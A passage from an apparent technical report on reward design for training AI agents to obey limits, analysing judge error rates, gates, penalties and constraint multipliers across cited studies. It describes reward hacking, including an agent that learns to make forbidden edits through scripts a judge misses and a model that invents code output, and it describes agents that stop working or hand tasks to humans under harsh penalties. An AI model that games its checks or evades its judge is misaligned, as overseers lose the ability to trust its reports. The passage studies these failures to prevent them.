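$$\text{Stay inside: } 0.475(1-f) + 0.025\,m \qquad \text{Range freely: } 0.25(1-f) + 0.55\,m$$

Without false alarms, Range freely wins once the miss rate exceeds about 43%. Partial credit under a product reward has the same threshold, because missing 43% of violations gives the same average reward as scoring each one 0.43. With 10% false alarms, the threshold falls to 39%.

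| Design | Exact judging | 10% false alarms, 20% misses |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: weights that favour Stay inside on both kinds of task | 0.545 to 0.8 | 0.78 to 1.14 |
| Gate, ordinary tasks: Stay inside against Range freely | 0.475 against 0.25 | 0.43 against 0.34 |
| Gate with a penalty: penalties that favour Stay inside on both kinds of task | 0.022 to 0.76 | 0.16 to 0.99 |

The gate with a penalty still leaves the most room, but its smallest workable penalty has risen sevenfold from 0.022. A developer who had chosen 0.05 as a safe value would now have an agent that ignores the limits on hard tasks.

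Random errors look milder in research on single rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealized model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of 1 − *f* − *m*. Errors slow training without changing the final result if it is positive, but the model gets steadily worse if it is negative. In experiments on Python problems, learning changed direction at the predicted point. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, and accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8.

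This reassurance doesn't apply to two combined rewards. Shrinking a single reward doesn't change which strategy is best, but shrinking only the intent term reduces its weight relative to the task reward, and that can change which strategy is best. Under the gate, the ranking on ordinary tasks reverses at a 43% miss rate, even though the judge is still much better than chance.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates them on a small calibration set and requires 1 − *f* − *m* to be positive. For the coding agent, a standard correction subtracts *m* from the judged score and divides by 1 − *f* − *m*. With the rates above, an attempt scores 1.14 if the judge passes it and −0.29 if the judge fails it. These scores average 1 for compliant attempts and 0 for violations.

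The correction does nothing if the training program normalizes the intent scores separately, because normalization removes any shift or change of scale. False alarms also do more harm in this case. If the agent breaks the limit in 5% of attempts and the groups are large, compliant attempts and violations score 4.6 standard deviations apart with exact judging. With the same error rates as before, the average gap is 2.0, so the penalty shrinks by more than half instead of by 30%.

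### A ceiling below the false-alarm rate

Under a ceiling, λ responds to the measured violation rate, not the true one. If the true rate is *v*, the measured rate is

$$v(1-m) + (1-v)f \;=\; f + v(1 - f - m)$$

The table shows what a 10% ceiling then permits on ordinary tasks.

| False alarms | Misses | True violation rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 52.7% |
| 0% | 20% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
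| 5% | 20% | 6.7% | 50.9% |
| 8% | 20% | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Missed violations loosen the ceiling slightly, whereas a false-alarm rate of a few percentage points can eliminate all the agent's successes. If 12% of compliant attempts set off a false alarm, even an agent that always stops has a measured violation rate of 12%, and λ rises in every round. If 20% of violations are also missed, stopping becomes the best strategy on hard tasks when λ passes 1.2 and on ordinary tasks when it passes 14.7. After that, the attempts in a group differ only in whether they set off a false alarm, so the model trains on pure noise while λ keeps rising.

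Two experiments show what happens to a multiplier when a limit is impossible to meet, although a faulty judge did not cause the problem in either. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) required a simulated game character never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without end and performance collapsed. Converting the multipliers into shares that add up to 1 kept training stable until the researchers replaced the limit with a feasible one. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained heating controllers to keep a house within temperature bounds at every step. No controller could do this, because a run could begin outside the bounds and the house had no cooling. The multiplier reached its cap of 100, fifty times the largest fixed weight they compared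 it with.

For the coding agent, the remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on attempts that people have checked, and to adjust the ceiling on the measured violation rate to account for them. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of compliant attempts and misses 20% of violations, a true violation rate of 10% corresponds to a measured rate of 17%.

Misses can also drive the multiplier λ up if one check sets λ and another scores the attempts. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) constructs a case in which λ responds to the true cost, but the estimate used to train the agent misses one unsafe action. λ grows forever and the agent stays unsafe. If the same faulty estimate were used for both, λ would stay low and there would be no sign of a problem.

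### Errors that the model learns to use

Errors are unlikely to stay independent of strategy during training, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose the judge catches outside edits made with the editing tool but misses those made by a script. If the agent starts out using scripts for 5% of its outside edits, the miss rate is 5%, which is harmless under every design. But if the agent came to make all its outside edits by script, the miss rate would be 100%, and no choice of weight, penalty or ceiling would fix this. On ordinary tasks the agent would earn 0.8 under the gate, against 0.475 for Stay inside. Under addition it would earn 0.8 + *w*, which is more than the 0.5 + 0.95*w* for Stay inside at any weight. Under a ceiling, its measured violation rate would be zero, although its true rate would be 60%.

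Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, compared with 85.6% under exact checking. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code it could not run and then make up the output. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it covered half as many errors.

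Egashira and colleagues found that whether a pattern spread depended mostly on how often the model already produced it and whether attempts containing it tended to be correct. Even a rare pattern could spread if it accompanied correct answers. Scripted edits outside the folder would meet that condition because they help the tests pass. The experiments used hand-planted errors on one kind of problem, so they are better evidence of how patterns spread than of how often this happens.

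In the same experiments, false alarms mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. A coding agent whose judge flagged every shell command as suspicious would probably learn to avoid the shell. That would be a nuisance, but the judge's error wouldn't reward violations.

The same drift occurs with real judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a language model marking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between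 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. A judge could easily make the same error with a two-part request such as "stay in this folder and leave the tests alone".

Occasional exact checks help. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, learning mostly returned to normal where accuracy had stalled, though the "python" case needed the checker at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the pattern, but alongside correct work. For the folder limit, a developer could run the file comparison on every attempt with little computation. For limits that need a judge, people would have to recheck a sample of the current model's attempts throughout training, because error rates measured beforehand go out of date.

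### Training only on limits that code can check

One response to judging errors is to leave judged limits out of training. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precision over Diversity* with 22,000 requests. Of these, 22.3% had limits that code can check, such as word counts, and 77.7% had limits that need judgment, such as tone. They trained four models with GRPO on each part and on the full set. Qwen3-32B judged the limits that need judgment, and an answer earned a reward only if it met every limit. The table shows average scores on five tests, two of which include judged limits.

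| Model | Before training | Code-checked only | Judged only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, code-checked constraints beat judged ones on average for all four models, with less than a third as many requests. They also conclude that code-checked constraints consistently beat the mixture, but their figures don't support that. The mixture was slightly ahead for two of the models, and it did at least as well for all four on CFBench, a test with judged constraints.

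The judge's misses are a plausible cause. Measured against human experts' labels, Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9% of the answers that broke a judged constraint, so it missed 79%. Judging each constraint separately lowered the miss rate to 45%. Both rates are above 43%, the point at which the gate starts to favour Range freely. Under addition, a miss rate of 79% would raise the weight needed on ordinary tasks from 0.545 to at least 2.6. Even the code checker missed 19% of violations.

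Zeng and colleagues also added misses to training on code-checked constraints by granting the full reward at random. A share of up to 10% did no harm, but larger shares lowered scores. At matched levels of error, all three kinds of training data gave nearly the same result on IFEval, which suggests that judging accuracy explains most of the difference between them on that benchmark.

Their own method drops requests on which the model never earned a reward during a trial run, and allows at most one judged constraint per request. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 64.79. Dropping those requests alone raised it to 62.73, so most of the gain came from that step and less from limiting judged constraints. Requests that give the model nothing to learn from are a familiar problem with strict gates.

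### Letting the judge count with code

*ScopeIF* keeps a language model as the judge but improves its accuracy. Its constraints apply to parts of an answer, such as "each title must contain eight words". A fixed program may fail to find the titles, and a language model often miscounts the words. The judge therefore reads the answer, writes a short program for that answer's layout, runs the program, and records each measured value beside the permitted range.

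Of 5,350 human-labelled constraints, GPT-OSS-120B judged 93.5% correctly with this method, 92.3% without tools and 86.0% with rule-based checking. Rule-based checking was also the least accurate option with the two other judge models tested, so checking with code is not necessarily more accurate. About a third of the constraints were violated, so even if every error at 93.5% accuracy were a missed violation, the judge would miss at most 19% of violations.

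Grading violations with the exponential decay described earlier also reduces the effect of small miscounts. Under *ScopeIF*'s settings, an answer of 101 words scores 0.94 against a 100-word limit, so miscounting by one word changes the score by 0.06 instead of 1. For a prohibition, the first violation cuts the score to 0.05. If files edited outside the folder were scored this way, one such edit would put the score far below the 0.43 at which violations begin to increase the reward, but overlooking the only outside edit would still cause a large scoring error.

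*ScopeIF* and Zeng and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B and reported the share of requests on which it met every constraint. *ScopeIF* also tested VerIF, an earlier method that uses the same 22,000 requests as Zeng and colleagues.

| Study | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | None | 85.8 | 24.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Code-checked only | 88.5 | 25.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Both kinds | 86.5 | 25.9 |
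| *ScopeIF* | None | 85.0 | 31.0 |
| *ScopeIF* | VerIF | 87.1 | 42.0 |
| *ScopeIF* | Full method | 90.4 | 53.7 |

*ScopeIF* and VerIF report IFBench scores for the untrained model that differ by 6.5 points, so the test conditions were not the same and only the gains are comparable. *ScopeIF*'s gains are much larger, but its data, judging and reward all differ from VerIF's. With the same data and judging, grading the violations gave an average over four tests 1.9 points higher than rewarding the share of constraints met, and 5.8 points higher than an all-or-nothing reward. No run isolates the effect of the better judge on training.

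The two studies are more compatible than their headline findings suggest, because *ScopeIF*'s constraints are varied but all objective, and Zeng and colleagues expect variety to help when judging is accurate. Neither study shows how to train safely on limits that remain a matter of opinion. A rough judge can still be useful for other purposes, such as producing the content score that kept answers from collapsing in Goldstein and colleagues' tests.

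## What each design costs in finished tasks

An agent that obeys a limit usually has fewer ways to finish a task, so some loss of success is normal. The size of the loss depends on what counts as a success. On ordinary tasks, a coding agent that switches from Range freely to Stay inside finishes 50% of its tasks instead of 80%. But 55 of every 80 successes under Range freely included a forbidden edit. If only successes within the limit count, the rate rises from 25% to 47.5%, so a requester who would have rejected forbidden edits gains from the switch.

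Such successes also occur in ordinary agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 tool-use tasks. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 11.4% of all runs they reached it and also caused damage the user had not authorized. Training that turned exactly those runs into failures would lower the reported success rate to 77.8% without losing any success the user had permitted. Most of these runs came from tasks with ambiguous instructions. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused damage.

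### Comparing agents at the same violation rate

Success rates are also hard to compare when two agents break the limit at different rates. The earlier strategy of opening one outside file when stuck finishes more tasks than Stay inside, but a mixture of Stay inside and Range freely finishes even more at the same violation rate. Each trained model gives only one point on the trade-off curve between task success and violations, so to compare two designs, a developer has to train each at several weights, penalties or ceilings and compare the curves.

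*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) makes this comparison in a survival game where breaking a rule, such as a ban on killing harmless animals, earns extra points. The methods included a weighted sum, an adjustable multiplier and a gate with a penalty. The gate counted an episode's points in full up to a permitted number of violations and hardly at all beyond it. When average points were plotted against average violations, all the methods lay on the same curve.

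At equal average points, the worst tenth of episodes did differ, averaging 2.20 violations with the weighted sum, 1.14 with the multiplier and 1.04 with the gate, which permitted one violation per episode. The sum and the multiplier let clean episodes make up for bad ones, while the gate applies to each episode separately. If a limit is scored only as kept or broken, the average already shows how many attempts broke it. The worst tenth adds information if the developer counts the files edited outside the folder in each attempt, or the violations each requester experiences.

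### Success the limit forbids and success that training loses

Suppose training leaves the coding agent with 5% violations and 42% success on ordinary tasks, 38 points below Range freely. The best possible success rate at 5% violations is 50%, so holding violations to 5% accounts for 30 of the lost points and poor training for the other 8. A better reward could recover only those 8. With real agents, nobody knows the best possible rate, but a developer can estimate which kind of loss has occurred.

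An agent that has only learned to respect a limit should work as well as before when the limit is lifted during testing. In Shen's computing tasks, the agent trained with a penalty did nearly as much work under full permission as the agent trained on the task alone. In the repair tasks, it did less than the original model, which suggests that training had reduced the agent's ability.

A developer can also enforce the limit with a separate program, without retraining the agent. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into a program that blocks forbidden tool calls. On simulated airline tasks, blocking these calls improved success, and the improvement was statistically significant for solving the same task two, three or four times in a row. A forbidden booking change fails the task anyway, so the agent does better if the program blocks the change and the agent has to plan again. Success did not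 fall on tasks where the program blocked nothing. If training an agent to obey the same rules reduced its success, the cause would be the training. The folder limit is different because edits outside the folder help the tests pass.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares methods for controlling heating and cooling, including a fixed penalty, a multiplier, and external enforcement. In external enforcement, a program adjusts the controller's actions until a model predicts that they will meet the service requirement. The program does this at every step, whereas the multiplier limits only the average violation.

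The same limits can also reduce task completion more for some models than for others. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* used preference training on refused calls to cut the share of attempts with a violation from about 37% to about 10% for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger model's completion rate rose slightly, but the smaller one's fell from 48.6% to 38.0%. The paper attributes this loss to training data that did not show some actions in both permitted and forbidden situations. Where the data covered both, the smaller model seems to have learned the difference. In 41 pairs of situations taken from training tasks, it never made the forbidden call, and it made the permitted call 24.4% of the time, up from 14.6%. Training it only on successful attempts without a refused call improved every measure without reducing task completion, so most of the loss was probably avoidable.

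Agents fail many tasks with prohibitions without breaking any of the prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* tested sixteen systems on 165 such tasks, or 2,640 runs. The agents obeyed every prohibition in 2,408 runs but met all the requirements in only 1,764. Of the 876 failed runs, 644 broke no prohibition but had some other error, such as a missing action or a wrong final record. If all 232 runs with a violation had succeeded, the success rate would have risen from 66.8% to 75.6%, still below the 82.1% on the 390 tasks without prohibitions.

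The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap between 66.8% and 82.1% doesn't measure how much the prohibitions reduce task completion. The compliance rate is also hard to interpret, because an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it recognized the rule, never got far enough to break it, or was never offered the tool. The success rate also depends on the benchmark's checks of the agent's actions and the final records. For four systems, grading only the final reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 points.

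### Three kinds of reward on one driving task

Girgis and colleagues compared fixed weights, a multiplied reward and adjustable penalties on the same driving task. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving at a time. The overall score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and other measures, multiplied by four pass-or-fail checks, so failing any check makes the score zero. The checks cover at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights.

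The first test stage used 450 real scenes, and the second used 5,462 synthetic ones, in which the car starts out of position and has to recover. Progress is measured against a rule-based planner's route. In the table, "fixed weights" is the best of the four versions tested, and the last three rows have a target of 99% for each of three checks.

| Training | Overall, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 | On drivable area, stage 1 | Overall, stage 2 | Progress, stage 2 |
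|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.836 | 78.9% | 0.444 | 0.878 |
| GRPO, multiplied reward | 0.612 | 0.944 | 80.0% | 0.381 | 0.979 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.890 | 76.5% | 0.385 | 0.944 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.721 | 89.1% | 0.536 | 0.767 |
| Constrained GRPO, scores summed first | 0.743 | 0.868 | 88.7% | 0.436 | 0.939 |
| Constrained GRPO, scores normalized first | 0.774 | 0.796 | 92.8% | 0.516 | 0.863 |

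With adjustable penalties and separate normalization, the overall first-stage score rose from 0.651 to 0.774, while progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796. Progress was also 0.094 lower than with fixed weights. Compliance reduced progress on this task, but these figures overstate the loss because a car that leaves the road still earns progress. Range freely's 80% success rate similarly includes forbidden repairs.

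The limits don't seem to rule out much progress. The rule-based planner, which has information about each scene that the trained models lack, stayed on the drivable area in 98.8% of first-stage scenes while setting the standard for progress. It avoided at-fault collisions slightly less often than Constrained GRPO did (94.4% against 95.7%). Much of the missing progress is therefore probably due to the trained planner's limited ability to make progress safely, so a more capable model might recover it.

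The multiplied reward's result looks more like a training failure than a loss caused by compliance. The reward was the overall score, yet training on it lowered that score in both stages. In the first stage, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. Girgis and colleagues explain that the learning signal disappears whenever an attempt fails a check. PPO trained on the same reward reached only 0.589 in the first stage, so GRPO's normalization can't be the whole explanation. The difference between training and test scenes may also have contributed, because a planner that passes nearly all the checks in easy scenes can raise its reward mainly by making more progress.

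PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with adjustable multipliers, avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of first-stage scenes but left the drivable area more often than Constrained GRPO and made less progress. In the second stage, it had the highest overall score of the trained planners. The two methods stayed within the limits at different rates, so the results don't show which loses less progress at the same level of compliance.

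The fixed-weight runs tested only two sets of weights, each with two ways of normalizing. Other weights might have done better, but a developer would have had to find them. The task also differs greatly from instruction following, because each attempt is one short plan, a program checks the limits exactly, and the limits come from the road rather than from a person's request.

### Making task success the constraint

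In a second test, Girgis and colleagues treated task success as the constraint. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as briefly as possible while meeting minimum rates for correctness, correct format and whole-number results. The minimum for correctness was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

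| Model size | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.629 (297) | 0.604 (347) | 0.712 (293) |
| 3 billion | 0.770 (330) | 0.642 (753) | 0.802 (350) |
| 7 billion | 0.768 (127) | 0.891 (328) | 0.887 (257) |

The largest accuracy gap between GDPO and Constrained GRPO is at 7 billion parameters, where GDPO's answers were only half as long. The two methods balanced brevity and correctness differently, and a heavier weight on correctness might have narrowed the gap. The smallest model gives a fairer comparison because the answers were almost equally long, and there Constrained GRPO was 8.3 points more accurate. At 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO nearly matched PPO-Lagrangian's accuracy with 22% fewer tokens. Summing the scores before normalizing them gave an accuracy of only 0.731 at that size.

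All the models met their correctness targets on the training problems but missed them on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model's correctness rate fell from at least 95% to 88.7%, so a developer should set a target somewhat above the rate that users need.

A developer could reverse the roles for the coding agent too, by minimizing violations while keeping success above a floor. With a floor of 50% on ordinary tasks, the agent would stay inside. Raising the floor to 60% would force it to range freely a third of the time, which would increase violations to 23.3%. A floor prevents the agent from drifting towards Stop, but if it is too high, the agent can't meet it without violations.

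### Fixed and adaptive penalties for agents

In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) tested fixed and adaptive penalties on customer-service agents that had to solve tasks while limiting excess tool calls and transfers to human staff. For the fixed penalties, they trained the agent with GRPO. For the adaptive penalties, they left the agent unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its instructions. The adaptive penalties' multipliers rose when the agent exceeded a limit. The table shows the share of tasks solved with Qwen3-32B.

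| Tasks | Before training | Loose fixed penalties | Strict fixed penalties | Adaptive, one rewrite | Adaptive, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 15% | 15% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Retail | 45% | 30% | 12.5% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Telecom | 25% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

Before training, the agent exceeded at least one limit in each domain. After every kind of training, it met them all. The strict penalties restrained the agent much more than the limits required. On retail tasks, where the limit on excess tool calls was 60%, the agent made 54.8% more calls than a reference solution under the loose penalties and 13.4% more under the strict ones. The share of tasks it solved also fell by a further 17.5 points under the strict penalties.

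The reward formula explains much of this. It adds reward for each tool call saved, even when the agent is well within the limit. Apart from a constant, an attempt with no calls gets 2 points under the strict penalties, while a correct solution with the reference number of calls gets 1. Under the loose penalties, both get 1. Because doing nothing gets at least as much reward as solving the task, the results are weak evidence about a fixed penalty that applies only to calls over the limit.

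The smaller Qwen3-8B avoided work in another way, by transferring conversations to human staff. Under the strict penalties, it made 60 transfers per 100 airline conversations, twice the permitted number, compared with 20 under the loose ones. Adaptive penalties can have a similar effect when a limit cannot be met. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, Dong and colleagues tightened the limit on excess tool calls until no instructions they found could meet it. The multiplier rose to its cap, and the final instructions led to 95 transfers per 100 conversations.

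The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive penalties, because the two methods changed different things. Each domain also had only 20 or 40 test tasks. The fall from 45% to 12.5% on retail is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 30% and 45% could be. In a small coding test, GPT-5-mini resolved 5 of 30 bug reports with both the original and the adaptively optimized instructions, but touched about 30% fewer files with the optimized ones. This is encouraging for a limit such as the folder rule, but with so few successes, the test could have missed a substantial drop in the success rate.

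Lamb and colleagues changed only the reward in their budget tests, and no design was best on every measure. The design that most often had the highest success within an individual budget subtracted a penalty only when an attempt went over budget, and the penalty grew smoothly with the overspending.

### Abilities that the reward does not score

Training can also weaken abilities that neither the task reward nor the intent term measures. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual model with GRPO on mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose by 36.07 points. Its F1 score fell by 19.32 points on questions about passages in Indian languages but rose by 11.71 on the same kind of test in English.

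They then trained a second version from the same starting point, adding tasks and rewards for following instructions in Indian languages. The table compares the two versions.

| Test | Before training | Original rewards | With added instruction and language rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | 86.76 |
| Instructions in Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | 72.29 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 72.92 | 74.38 | 65.42 |
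| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.35 | 61.27 | 48.21 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 66.67 | 77.26 | 63.34 |

The second version, which added rewards, scored 13.06 points lower than the first on programming, and lower than the model before training. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs real software, it scored 10.60 points lower than the first. A developer who checked only MATH and instruction following would have seen no loss. The added rewards may not have caused the lower scores, because Raj and colleagues also changed the mix of tasks, the group size and the normalization, and trained each version only once.

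The gain on MATH also needs careful interpretation, because about 95% of it came with a change in format. The scoring program looks for a final answer in a box. The share of answers with one rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Some of the earlier unboxed answers may have been correct. A developer who mistakes better formatting for better ability could also mistake a later drop in the score for a loss of ability.

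### The designs side by side

The table shows how much each design lowered or raised task success, where this was measured. The results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Behaviour favoured | Main failure | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive weighting | Breaking a limit whenever it adds enough success | Ignores limits at low weights and stops working at high ones | About half a point of bug-localization F1 in PPP, but 32.5 points on retail tasks with the strict penalties of Dong and colleagues |
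| Gate on the limits | Success within the limits | Learns nothing when no attempt passes, and has little to lose when stuck | Overall driving score fell from 0.651 to 0.612 for Girgis and colleagues |
| Adherence as a bonus for success | Success first, then adherence | More violations on tasks likely to fail | None on AIME with GDPO, where accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.7% |
| Product of graded scores | High scores on both | Mild violations pay when the task score is low | None in GR³'s length tests, which did not involve forbidden actions |
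| Penalty on the violating action | Avoiding that action | Can also suppress permitted uses of it | 12.2% to 9.7% of tasks for Li and Shi, within the noise |
| Constrained optimization | The most success the ceiling allows | Uses up the permitted violations, and fails if the ceiling is impossible | Driving progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796 for Girgis and colleagues, while the overall score rose to 0.774 |
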